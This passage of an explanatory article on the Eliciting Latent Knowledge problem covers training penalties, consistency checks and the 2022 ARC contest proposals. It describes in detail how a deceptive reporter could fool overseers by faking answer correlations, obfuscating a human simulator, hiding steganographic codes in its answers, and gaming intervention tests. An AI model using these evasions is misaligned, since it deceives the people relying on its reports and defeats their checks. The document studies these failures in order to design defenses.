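Here *L* is the share of labels a reporter gets wrong, *C* is the quantity being penalized, such as the reporter's size, and λ (lambda) is a weight the developer chooses. If every label is correct, *L* is zero for both reporters, so the reporter with the lower *C* has the lower total for any positive λ.

The impossibility theorem for perfect labels doesn't rule this out, because a penalty on size or speed removes the indifference that Friedl and colleagues assume.

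### How many wrong labels the translator can survive

Real labels contain systematic errors, which the simulator copies and the translator doesn't. Write ε for the share of labels with such an error, and *C*ₜ and *C*ₛ for the costs of the translator and the simulator. The translator's total is ε + λ*C*ₜ, and the simulator's is λ*C*ₛ. The translator's total is lower when

ε < λ × (*C*ₛ − *C*ₜ)

The tolerable error rate is therefore the weight times the translator's cost advantage. Random slips still cancel out.

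In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 labels are wrong because the labeler mistook a glass copy for the diamond. Suppose the translator has a penalty of 0.7 and the simulator has a penalty of 1. A third reporter uses the crude rule "answer no only if the pedestal looks empty". Its penalty is only 0.1, but its answers differ from 200 of the labels.

| Reporter | Wrong labels | Cost | Total at λ = 0.001 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.04 |
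|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10 | 0.7 | 0.0017 | **0.0080** | 0.0290 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 1.0 | **0.0010** | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Crude rule | 200 | 0.1 | 0.0201 | 0.0210 | **0.0240** |

With a weight of 0.01, the translator would still score better than the simulator with up to 29 wrong labels. A larger weight allows more wrong labels, but if it is too large, training selects the crude rule. In this example, no weight would make training select the translator if its answers differed from more than 66 labels.

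If the translator's penalty is larger than the simulator's, the right-hand side of the condition is negative. Training then favors the simulator even when the labels are perfect, and giving the penalty more weight makes this worse. The method therefore needs a penalty that is smaller for the translator than for the simulator.

The condition also shows a case that the theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't cover. The theorem applies only to agents that earn the highest possible reward, and the translator that scores best at a weight of 0.01 gives up the reward for ten labels to get a lower penalty.

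Ordinary training may already contain a penalty like this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a compression problem. The learner has to record a model, then record whatever the model fails to predict about the labels, in as few bits as possible. For *N* labels, the expected length is, apart from a constant,

size of the model + *N* × extra bits per label

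Dividing by *N* gives the earlier formula with a weight of 1/*N*, so the preference for small models weakens as the dataset grows. Suppose the simulator takes 3,000 more bits than the translator, and each wrong label adds ten extra bits to the translator's total. (That is about right if the translator gave the recorded answer a probability of one in 1,000.) Their totals are then equal at 300 wrong labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the translator has the shorter total with 100,000 labels (100 errors), but the simulator does with a million (1,000 errors).

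Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was a simple but unreliable clue, and a small watermark was a more complicated clue that could fail in new settings. The theory predicted that with more data, networks would switch from color to the digit's shape in one setup and from shape to the watermark in another, and the networks did both.

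If the same holds for reporters, collecting more labels can help or hurt. When the translator is simpler, more labels with the same error rate will eventually favor the simulator. When the simulator is simpler, more labels can favor the translator, but only if enough of them come from cases the simulator gets wrong, such as tampering by an operator.

### A penalty on size

The simulator must contain everything a person uses to interpret the footage, including how thieves behave, how doors work and how to weigh the evidence. The translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, and can leave out the relationships between the concepts because the predictor has already inferred what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter's complexity. Their pseudocode adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters. Common alternatives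 they mention are weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail.

A developer could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model of human thinking. Even one trustworthy answer would be useful, because the developer could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

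The counterexample is a predictor with a very large Bayes net. The simulator's size depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator can keep growing. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the room as solid objects, the translator has to identify which objects are people. If it models the room as molecules, atoms or fields, the translator also has to specify how these make up the objects. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. But they think translation may already be quite complex for the deep learning models of 2021.

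The comparison can be made more exact in the Game of Life, where most of the translator's complexity comes from its dictionary from objects to cell patterns, and most of the simulator's comes from the people's rules for how objects behave. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square of cells, so it can be written down in nine bits, one per cell. An irregular spaceship that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take a million bits. The people's rule for the spaceship might be "has size 400,000 and moves diagonally", and writing the number 400,000 takes only 19 bits. The dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules grow much more slowly, so with large enough objects the simulator is simpler than the translator.

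The person being simulated might also become more complex, since people with AI assistants learn more as computing power grows. This would help the translator only if it continued indefinitely. There may be a limit to how much people can understand by doing science. If there is, a large enough predictor would still make the translation longer than the simulation.

### A penalty on computation time

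A simulator has to reconstruct what happened from the footage, even to answer one simple question. The translator can look up the result in the predictor, which has already done its own inference. A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the translator because it reuses the predictor's work.

A large predictor is again a problem, because it can slow the translator down. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. But the simulator's running time isn't fixed either. The simulators that remain after training on better labels do the best inference they can, which takes more computation as the cases get harder.

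This is why reusing the predictor's work could help more with time than with size. Reuse can save at most as many parameters as a model of human thinking contains, and that number doesn't grow with the predictor. It can also save up to the time that human-style inference would take, and that time has no such limit.

For a speed penalty to favor the translator, the training data would need cases with enough possible explanations of the footage to make the simulator slower. Suppose the translator reads 50,000 variables at one operation each, and the simulator tests possible explanations at 1,000 operations each. With ten explanations, the simulator needs 10,000 operations and is faster. With 100, it needs 100,000 and the translator is faster. If a larger predictor forces the translator to read five million variables, the translator is faster only when there are more than 5,000 explanations.

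Christiano and colleagues take their counterexample from the easy cases. On a case as hard as deciphering an encrypted message, the predictor would probably fail too. The useful cases lie in between, where the problem is hard for someone reasoning from the footage but the predictor has already solved it. Reading the predictor's solution must also save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could take. Nobody has shown how to build a dataset of such cases, and the attempt could fail in the Game of Life, for example. To find a large object there, the translator has to compare every cell in the object's pattern, while people observe only coarse counts and can check these against their rules quickly.

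Even so, they consider this counterexample more hopeful than the previous ones, because they can't rule out a dataset that would work. They would also settle for a reporter that isn't completely honest. If the fastest reporter used direct translation for part of its work, a developer might be able to extract that part.

### A penalty on reading late variables

The predictor computes the forecast footage last, because its task is then complete. The simulator needs that footage, while the translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond. One could therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalize it for all the computation that produced them. In a neural network, this is like attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring the ones attached early.

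The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which carry no penalty, and repeat the whole prediction. Christiano and colleagues combine the two penalties by giving the reporter the random numbers from which the predictor generates a state *z*, instead of *z* itself. The reporter must then compute any variable it uses, and a late variable takes longer because it depends on earlier ones.

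Suppose the predictor works through a day at the vault in 100 steps. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at step 60, and at step 90 the screen rips. The translator can answer "no, it's gone" after step 60. The simulator has to continue to step 90 to find out that a person will see the rip. If the screen never rips, the simulator has to continue to the end, because a clue might still appear.

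However, a reporter doesn't have to wait for the footage if it can tell earlier what people will believe. It can go through the predictor's computation from the beginning and stop as soon as it has a good argument for an answer. An honest reporter would answer "yes" only once it had established that the diamond was safe. A bad one could also answer "yes" once it had established that people would *think* the diamond was safe, so it would sometimes finish sooner.

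In the counterexample, a very competent robber tampers with the camera at step 30 so that it always shows a safe diamond. The robber will steal the diamond at step 60 only if nobody can detect the theft. At step 30, it isn't yet clear whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that nobody watching will believe it was. The bad reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe, while the translator continues to step 60 and reports the theft.

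This shortcut can develop even if the training data contains no hidden thefts. Suppose that in some training cases the diamond stays where it is, and the predictor first computes that people will see no sign of a theft and only later that nobody will attempt one. A reporter that stops after the early steps gives the same correct answer as the translator and has a lower penalty.

### A penalty on working with many predictors

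The translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Most changes to the predictor would change what those variables represent and turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The simulator needs only the variables for the actions and the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents these in the same way.

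Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for the number of predictors it works with. The justification is that a translation contains a lot of information about the predictor it translates. The same parameters can describe both the reporter and part of the predictor, so a long translation may add little to the combined description of the two.

Nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter, so their algorithm estimates how hard it is to find one. It starts from the real predictor and searches for a smaller one for which the reporter's answers still look plausible. Write *P* for the size of the real predictor, *A* for the size of the smallest alternative, and *R* for the size of the reporter. If every alternative gives equally plausible answers, the penalty comes to

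(*P* − *A*) + *R*

The difference *P* − *A* is the part of the predictor that the reporter doesn't help to describe.

A bad reporter could get around a penalty on *P* − *A* alone by memorizing the predictor it expects. Before each answer, it would spot-check random parts of the predictor against its memorized copy. If they matched, it would answer as a human simulator would, and otherwise it would give nonsense. It would then work with exactly one predictor, and the checks would take very little time. The sizes in the table are made up, and the "checking simulator" is this memorizing reporter.

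| Predictor | Reporter | *R* | *A* | *P* − *A* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (*P* = 100) | Direct translator | 20 | 90 | 10 | **30** |
| | Human simulator | 5 | 10 | 90 | 95 |
| | Checking simulator | 105 | 100 | 0 | 105 |
| Small (*P* = 10) | Direct translator | 20 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| | Human simulator | 5 | 4 | 6 | **11** |
| | Checking simulator | 15 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

The checking simulator always has the smallest *P* − *A*, but it has to store a copy of the predictor. When the predictor is large, the copy makes the reporter so big that the translator has the lowest penalty. When the predictor is small, the copy adds little to the reporter's size. The translation also gains little from double duty, and even the ordinary simulator has a lower penalty than the translator.

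A predictor can be short to describe and still have an enormous number of variables. The Game of Life applies three rules to every cell, and a predictor that reasons about atoms could likewise apply a few laws to every atom. A single predictor of this kind could defeat this penalty as well as the penalties on size and time. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the matter completely settled, because a good predictor of the real world also has to describe how things start out, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that description can't be short. They doubt that this saves the method, because the simulator describes that part equally well.

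The estimate also depends on the search for alternatives, so a reporter could lower its penalty by making that search intractable, even if smaller predictors existed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related strategy of penalizing reporters that are *close* to being consistent with many predictors. This should catch a simple checking simulator, because deleting the check leaves an ordinary human simulator. But the post describes simulators so obfuscated that unscrambling one would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. If the check were obfuscated in the same way, no small change would remove it.

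### Which penalties came closest

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favored the translator. By the end of their work on penalties, they thought several techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty existed.

They were particularly optimistic about combining the penalties on computation time and late variables with checks that answers are consistent with one another, because of how these penalties affect a bad reporter. The reporter in the early-tampering story looks for an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. To recognize an argument that the diamond is safe, it needs something like direct translation. If developers knew every other shortcut such a reporter used, they could search for a translator that scored well in combination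 with those shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator.

Researchers generally won't know the shortcuts, so Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them with imitative generalization, which searches for information people can use. A person with AI assistance would try to answer the training questions at the lowest possible penalty, and the search would look for information that helped. Some of this information would be shortcuts, and some, with luck, would be the translation. The same person would then use it to answer as well as they could, ignoring the penalty.

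Christiano and colleagues see a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this plan to work. The plan also requires the search to produce the translation in a form people can use, which may take more resources than leaving it inside a network.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes penalizing reporters that work with many predictors as having significant promise when the reporter is much smaller than the predictor, which it treats as the typical case. This agrees with the arithmetic in the table. The counterexample requires a predictor small enough for the reporter to contain a copy of it, and large neural networks have very many parameters. The possibility of such a small predictor is a good reason to reject the method under the worst-case standard, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail on an actual network.

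If they were given a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of these penalties and distrust any plan if even one reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that fails on new cases will probably fail by giving the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it. This would stop working if training rewarded any reporter for giving alarming answers or for disagreeing with the others.

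### Is translation simpler in real networks?

All four counterexamples assume a predictor that is hard to translate in some way. Nobody has shown that actual networks are like this, and there are good arguments that they aren't.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human concepts. A model that predicts such text well probably has its own representations of diamonds and thefts, so a translator would only need to locate them. The model's concepts might then stay close to human ones as models grow.

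Another argument puts a limit on how long a description of the translator needs to be. Imagine a list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that are too hard for any person, along with the correct answers, which take 1,000 bits to write down. A human simulator would get many of the questions wrong, so "the simplest reporter that gets all of these right" might be a short description of the translator, even if the translator itself is complicated. But nobody has such a list, and finding that reporter could take an astronomical amount of computation. A penalty on the size of a network's parameters also does not measure the length of the shortest description.

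Experiments with flawed labels give the optimistic view some support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses one in which a strong language model learned a task from a weaker model's labels. The strong model was reliably better at recovering the correct answers if it first had some training related to the task that used no labels. The extra training probably made the relevant concept more prominent, and so made the correct answers simpler to learn.

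However, the prominence of human concepts can also help the simulator, because it may be able to reuse the language model's existing knowledge of people. Both reporters might then be short, and a penalty on size could favor either. A penalty on computation time could also favor either if the model has already computed what its evaluator would think.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* itself warns that some mistakes are simple enough for a model to learn in training. Its example is sycophancy. If evaluators often reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a short rule that reduces loss a lot. A general preference for simplicity would make training more likely to produce such a rule.

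Showing that networks prefer simple functions is therefore not enough. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a common explanation of why neural networks generalize well identifies a bias toward simple models but doesn't establish why that bias is a good one. A complete explanation would have to show that the bias suits the task. For a reporter, this means showing that honest answers are the simpler ones for the particular model and questions involved.

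The strength of the bias also depends on how developers build the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a way to adjust it by learning new activation functions, the functions that a network's units apply to their inputs. On some tasks, the simplicity bias of networks with the popular ReLU function was not the best one. The paper also mentions shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue that fails in new situations, as a known case where the bias does harm. A human simulator would be such a shortcut if it were the simpler reporter. A developer who knew that it was simpler could try a network with a weaker bias, but one who guessed wrong would remove the translator's advantage.

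Measurements could replace some of this guesswork. To test their theory, Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of functions with prequential coding, which adds up the bits a network needs to record each new label as it learns. Researchers could do the same for two reporters attached to the same model, one trained on what is true and the other on what an evaluator would believe. They would need cases in which the evaluator is wrong and somebody else knows the answer. The result would show which reporter takes fewer bits to learn for that model, though the order might reverse for a larger model with less familiar concepts.

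## Cross-checking answers, and the 2022 prize proposals

Penalties on size, speed and inputs depend on how a reporter produces its answers. Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing the answers with one another. A human simulator handles each piece of footage separately, so nothing ensures that its answers agree. A direct translator's answers all come from the predictor, so they should already be consistent.

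Suppose two plans have almost the same actions and footage, but somebody tampers with the camera in plain view in one and just out of view in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the visible case, a person comparing the two might suspect that it reports tampering only when people could notice it.

### Questioning witnesses separately

Police question two witnesses in separate rooms because it is hard to keep a false story consistent without knowing what the other witness has been asked. Christiano and colleagues draw a similar comparison to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. There, a powerful "prover" tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true.

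A single prover can compute the most convincing reply to each question in polynomial space, meaning memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The verifier therefore can't learn anything from the prover that would take more memory to check. Two provers who can't communicate need a story that holds up whatever the verifier asks each of them. Finding such a story for a false claim is generally impossible even in exponential time, so honesty is the best strategy for a much wider range of claims.

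A reporter is in a similar position if it answers a question about one input without knowing which other inputs a person will compare it with. To keep a false story consistent, it might have to consider an enormous number of other inputs. If this takes longer than translation, a penalty on computation time will favor the honest reporter.

But the verifier in the theory has a test that false claims reliably fail. The people checking a reporter only know which patterns look odd to them, and a false story might contain none of those.

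### Tampering at 49% or 1%

Christiano and colleagues illustrate one such pattern with numbers. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of these plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This feature, X, looks innocuous, but it can corrupt nearby memory and give control of the camera. The predictor models this effect and puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and so still estimates 1%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of really stopping the robber, and both treat this as independent of tampering.

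The diamond looks safe if either event happens. To get the chance of that, add the two probabilities and subtract the chance of both:

Predictor: 49% + 1% − 0.49% = 49.51%

Person: 1% + 1% − 0.01% = 1.99%

Christiano and colleagues round these to 50% and 2%.

The direct translator passes on the predictor's view. It reports tampering in 49% of cases with X, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.49%. Because 0.49% is exactly 49% of 1%, its answers show no correlation between tampering and a safe diamond.

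The human simulator takes only the footage from the predictor. In 50.49% of cases the footage shows a theft, and it reports neither event. In the other 49.51% the diamond looks safe, and it reasons as the person would about the cause:

P(tampering | looks safe) = 1% / 1.99% ≈ 50.3%

P(diamond safe | looks safe) = 1% / 1.99% ≈ 50.3%

P(both | looks safe) = 0.01% / 1.99% ≈ 0.5%

Multiplying each by 49.51% gives its share of all cases with X.

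| Cases with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| Diamond safe, no tampering | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| All tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| All safe diamonds | 1% | 24.9% |
| "Both" if the events were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

The simulator reports both events together only about one twenty-fifth as often as it would if they were independent. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, that is a correlation of about −0.32. (Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's "both" at 0.5%, but that is its share of the cases that look safe. Its share of all cases with X is half that.)

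The correlation appears because either event alone would explain why the diamond looks safe. Once a person assumes tampering, they have no reason to suppose that the vault also stopped the robber. This is sensible in any single case, but over many cases a person would notice that the diamond looks safe 25 times as often as expected and conclude that X does something. The simulator starts again from the person's original beliefs on every input, so its answers never reflect what the person would have learned.

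To turn this into a check, developers would sample many of the predictor's states and ask the reporter four yes-or-no questions about each: whether X is present, whether anyone has tampered with the camera, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. They would count how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurred, and a person would penalize implausible patterns.

The suspicious correlation can also be positive. Suppose people thought tampering and a real defense were independent and each 50% likely, so they expected the diamond to look safe 75% of the time, but the predictor forecast this only 10% of the time. The simulator would then report each event in 6.7% of cases and both together in 3.3%, compared with 0.4% if the reports were independent. The check therefore has to determine whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, and penalize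 the correlation a simulator would produce in that case.

An honest reporter may also report a negative correlation, for instance if the vault has the resources either to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both. Christiano and colleagues claim that the simulator's negative correlation would still be larger. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the simulator's answers don't depend on how the two events are related in the predictor's model. For example, there might be a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a real defense, but no chance of both. The honest reporter would report "both" in 0% of cases and the simulator in 0.25%, so the check would penalize the honest reporter slightly more. This should be uncommon, since the two events would have to be far more negatively correlated in reality than people expect.

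### How a bad reporter could fake the correlations

A bad reporter can start with the human simulator's answers and correct them. It looks for a feature of the current input that would make the simulator's answers about two other things suspiciously correlated. It then shifts its answers to offset that correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage, and repeats this for other features until its penalty is low enough.

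In the example, it would replace some of its "one or the other" answers with "both". If it reported tampering in 29% of cases with X, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in 8.4%, the two events would look independent and the diamond would still look safe in 49.5% of cases. It could also swap the honest figures, reporting a real defense in 49% of cases and tampering in 1%, so that X appeared to protect the diamond. A person who knows only that the diamond looks safe more often with X can't use this check to distinguish the swapped figures from the honest ones.

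Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating consistency checks always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, but people also choose between consistent stories using other preferences, such as for simple models that have worked before. A bad reporter could even overcorrect and get a lower penalty than an honest one. Ideally the honest reporter would get the lowest penalty, but this is hard to arrange because people's own beliefs contain systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea whether this rules out consistency checks altogether.

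Faking also takes computation. The reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X, and the obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on several inputs with X. A commenter on the contest announcement thought this would probably be slower than honest translation.

In the report's counterexample, the bad reporter avoids this computation by querying a model of intermediate size. Suppose the person's model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N*, and the predictor 10¹² × *N*. If computation is proportional to size, querying the intermediate model 1,000 times takes 2,000*N* units of computation. A translator that has to read the whole predictor once needs 500 million times as much. The intermediate model only has to predict that the diamond looks safe far more than 2% of the time when X is present, and it can do this without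 representing memory corruption.

However, this works only if the intermediate model knows about most of the human errors that the checks would reveal, and nobody has shown this for a real predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They think there may well be a consistency check that gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

It is also unsettled what such checks should measure. People may know that a block usually stays where it is, or that one event makes another more likely, without knowing exact probabilities. A check has to allow for mistakes in these beliefs and still rule out some answers.

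Consistency might also make the translator shorter. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, a reporter could specify only that diamonds are rare, hard, and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and training would fill in an arrangement of quarks that fits. The human simulator needs everything a person knows about diamonds, so it could be longer. But "whatever a person would take for a diamond" might fit the description too, and nobody knows whether a short description can exclude it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, an idea related to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

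### The contest

Other people began suggesting solutions soon after the report came out. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answered several that depended either on another sensor or experiment exposing the tampering, or on hidden tampering resembling the visible kind.

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest with a deadline of February 15 and prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. It also gave retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for earlier proposals. To win, an entry had to survive all the counterexamples so far, so that the judges could break it only by assuming something new about the world, but it didn't have to solve the problem. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the contest was mostly a way to find researchers the center might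 hire.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in awards after judges read 30 proposals from 25 people. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he couldn't accept a prize because he was on the organization's board. The Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals by the time it published the full results in March. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

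### Rewarding informative answers

Since only a direct translator can distinguish situations that look identical on camera, several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more.

A simulator can get this reward by answering at random. Suppose a person who watched the footage would be 80% sure that the diamond was there. The reporter can use irrelevant details of the predictor's state as a source of randomness, answering "yes" in 80 states out of 100 and "no" in the other 20. If the diamond is actually gone in 90 of the 100, an honest reporter's answers vary less, so the random answers get more reward. This counterexample requires no new assumption. The best entries of this kind received honorable mentions.

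The largest group of prizewinners proposed training a second AI to perform a task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. The most common task was to guess the predictor's internal state.

A reporter can hide messages in its answers, a technique called steganography. With eight equally good ways to say "yes", each choice of wording can carry three bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 3,000 bits about the predictor's state, even if every answer is wrong about the diamond. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another.

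These restrictions still leave room for a code. Many states of the world could produce the same footage, and the reporter can choose among them to send its message. In the judges' extreme example, a reporter could say almost anything about the dark side of the moon without contradicting its other answers. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions. But the footage may also leave open whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The judges weren't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. They awarded prizes because they had to assume that it sometimes could.

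Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for helping a person predict future footage. The human simulator is better at this than an honest reporter, because it describes a world that works as the person expects and leads to the right footage. An honest account of some unfamiliar kind of tampering might leave the person unable to predict what the camera would show.

### Detecting the simulator

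Some entrants proposed checking whether the reporter contains the model of human reasoning that a simulator needs. Developers could train a separate AI to predict people's answers from the reporter's internal activity, including their answers to questions they were unsure about. If access to that activity made the predictions much easier, the reporter would probably be a simulator. Another test would measure how much developers had to change the reporter to make it good at predicting people. An unsuccessful entrant described a related plan in the comments on the contest announcement, in which developers would deliberately train a human simulator and penalize the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation.

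The judges' counterexample was the obfuscated simulator mentioned earlier. Many experts think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it. A much weaker disguise would be enough to pass the tests that entrants proposed. If simulating people takes far less computation than translating, a reporter can include the disguise and still use less computation than the translator. It could avoid the penalty on similar computation just by wasting some time.

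Other entries restricted what the reporter could read from the predictor, in the hope of leaving out the forecast footage. The counterexample depends on who chooses what it reads:

- If the reporter chooses as it goes, it can stop once it knows what people will believe, as in the earlier story of the robber who tampers first.
- If developers choose a fixed set of variables for each question, an honest reporter may not find what it needs. A predictor might keep a running list of claims about the world, in which the claim about the diamond could be anywhere.
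- If chance decides, the simulator may need so few variables that almost every selection large enough for translation is also enough for simulation.

Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough for the reporter to answer a set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. In the judges' counterexample, the compressor simulates a person to work out how they would answer each question, then stores those answers in as few bits as possible. This discards everything that means nothing to people, so the result is shorter than any summary that would allow honest translation. But the simplest way to do this is to go through every possible world, and the judges weren't sure a practical shortcut existed. They still thought compression made a bad reporter's job harder.

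### Small changes and interventions

Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round award, proposed that a reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the second time, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record the movement. The direct translator says every time that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says so nine times and then switches to saying that it is safe.

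To penalize such jumps, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the distance between two of the predictor's states. This fails if the predictor describes the world in sentences, because adding "not" changes the text only slightly but can change the diamond's location in the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too. Making the predictor represent the world more smoothly might not help, since a tiny change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

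Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. Suppose the reporter answers that no robber entered the vault. Developers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that one did, then rerun the later steps of the prediction. They ask about the diamond, the doors and the alarm, and a person judges whether the new answers are plausible. With a direct translator, the change should add a robber to the events the predictor is modelling, and the rerun should produce the consequences. With an ordinary human simulator, the change might only alter the footage, which the predictor computes last, so it would have no further consequences.

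The judges described a reporter that could pass this test without translating anything. It checks one small part of the predictor's computation and simulates a person as long as that part looks normal. If somebody has altered that part, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose a robber entered", and answers as a person imagining that situation would. Encoding the message takes only a tiny change to the predictor, so the search for the smallest change will find it, and the person will find all the answers plausible.

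Another prizewinning idea was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and to penalize each reporter only for how much it differs from the previous reporter. Translation may be the simplest strategy for the first predictor's reporter, and small updates might then keep the later reporters honest.

A predictor can pick up a new way of thinking. In the Game of Life, it might start by reasoning about gliders and then begin to reason about cells as well, giving the new method little weight at first. An honest reporter would need a new dictionary at once. If the dictionary takes 10,000 bits and a human simulator takes 3,000, adding the simulator is the smaller change. The reporter would then translate some of what the predictor knows and simulate a person for the rest.

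The predictor could also hand over part of its work to an AI that reasons in human concepts. This would help only if the predictor described the situation in a form that AI could use, and honest translation is one way to do that. In the judges' counterexample, the predictor instead describes a fictional room where what happens next depends on the output of a computer in the corner. The other AI then works out that output, which is a calculation the predictor needs, even though the description has almost nothing to do with the vault.

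### More data and more reporters

Some entrants proposed training the reporter on answers from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in the series, who can still miss some tampering. Labeling each answer with the evaluator's level wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows what the reporter would do at a level that never occurred in training.

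Simulated vaults would provide correct labels, since their designers know where the diamond is. However, the simulations would have to resemble the real world very closely, and honesty learned in them might not carry over to it. Developers could train an AI to produce more realistic simulations, but they would then have to find out what that AI knew.

Training many reporters and keeping those that agree won't filter out human simulators if training favors them, because most of the reporters will be simulators and will agree with one another.

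### What the contest settled

The Alignment Research Center was surprised by the number and quality of the entries. It learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches that it had already considered. That suggests the organization hadn't overlooked an easy solution, although the entrants had all started from the same report and its list of strategies. The announcement had offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising new idea, or for one that could only be broken with another new idea, and nobody won more than $20,000.

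Winning a prize didn't mean that a method was likely to work, and the judges warned that not winning was weak evidence about an idea's value. They acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If translating is simpler and faster in a real network, a disguise or a secret code only makes the simulator more complex and slower, and some of the rejected methods might work. The contest couldn't test this, because the judges evaluated the entries by argument instead of running them.

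The judges also left some arguments unfinished. They hadn't found a definition of continuity that favored the translator, but they didn't prove that none exists. They expected the best compressor to combine something like direct translation with human simulation. When it announced the contest, the Alignment Research Center had written that better data alone probably couldn't solve ELK, and that a solution would probably have to penalize something about the model's structure. It thought the most likely surprise was a way to make cheating computationally difficult, perhaps with consistency checks. The entries that used such checks against hidden messages came closest to doing this, since the judges could defeat them only by assuming that a reporter could still find an efficient code.

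## Reading the answer from the model's internal activity

Researchers could try to find where the predictor's internal state represents a hidden theft and read that representation directly, instead of training a reporter to describe the state. This is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, which traces a network's computation. In the simplest case, a single neuron would be active whenever the predictor represents a diamond as being in the room, and the vault's owner would only have to check that neuron.

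Christiano and colleagues argue that looking inside the model doesn't by itself avoid the choice between the two reporters. A predictor that models people may have a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" as well as one for "there is a diamond". Like the two reporters, these neurons agree in every case that people understand. If the neurons are this simple, their connections to other neurons might reveal which is which. For example, the neuron for human belief should depend on what the camera shows, while the neuron for the diamond should not.

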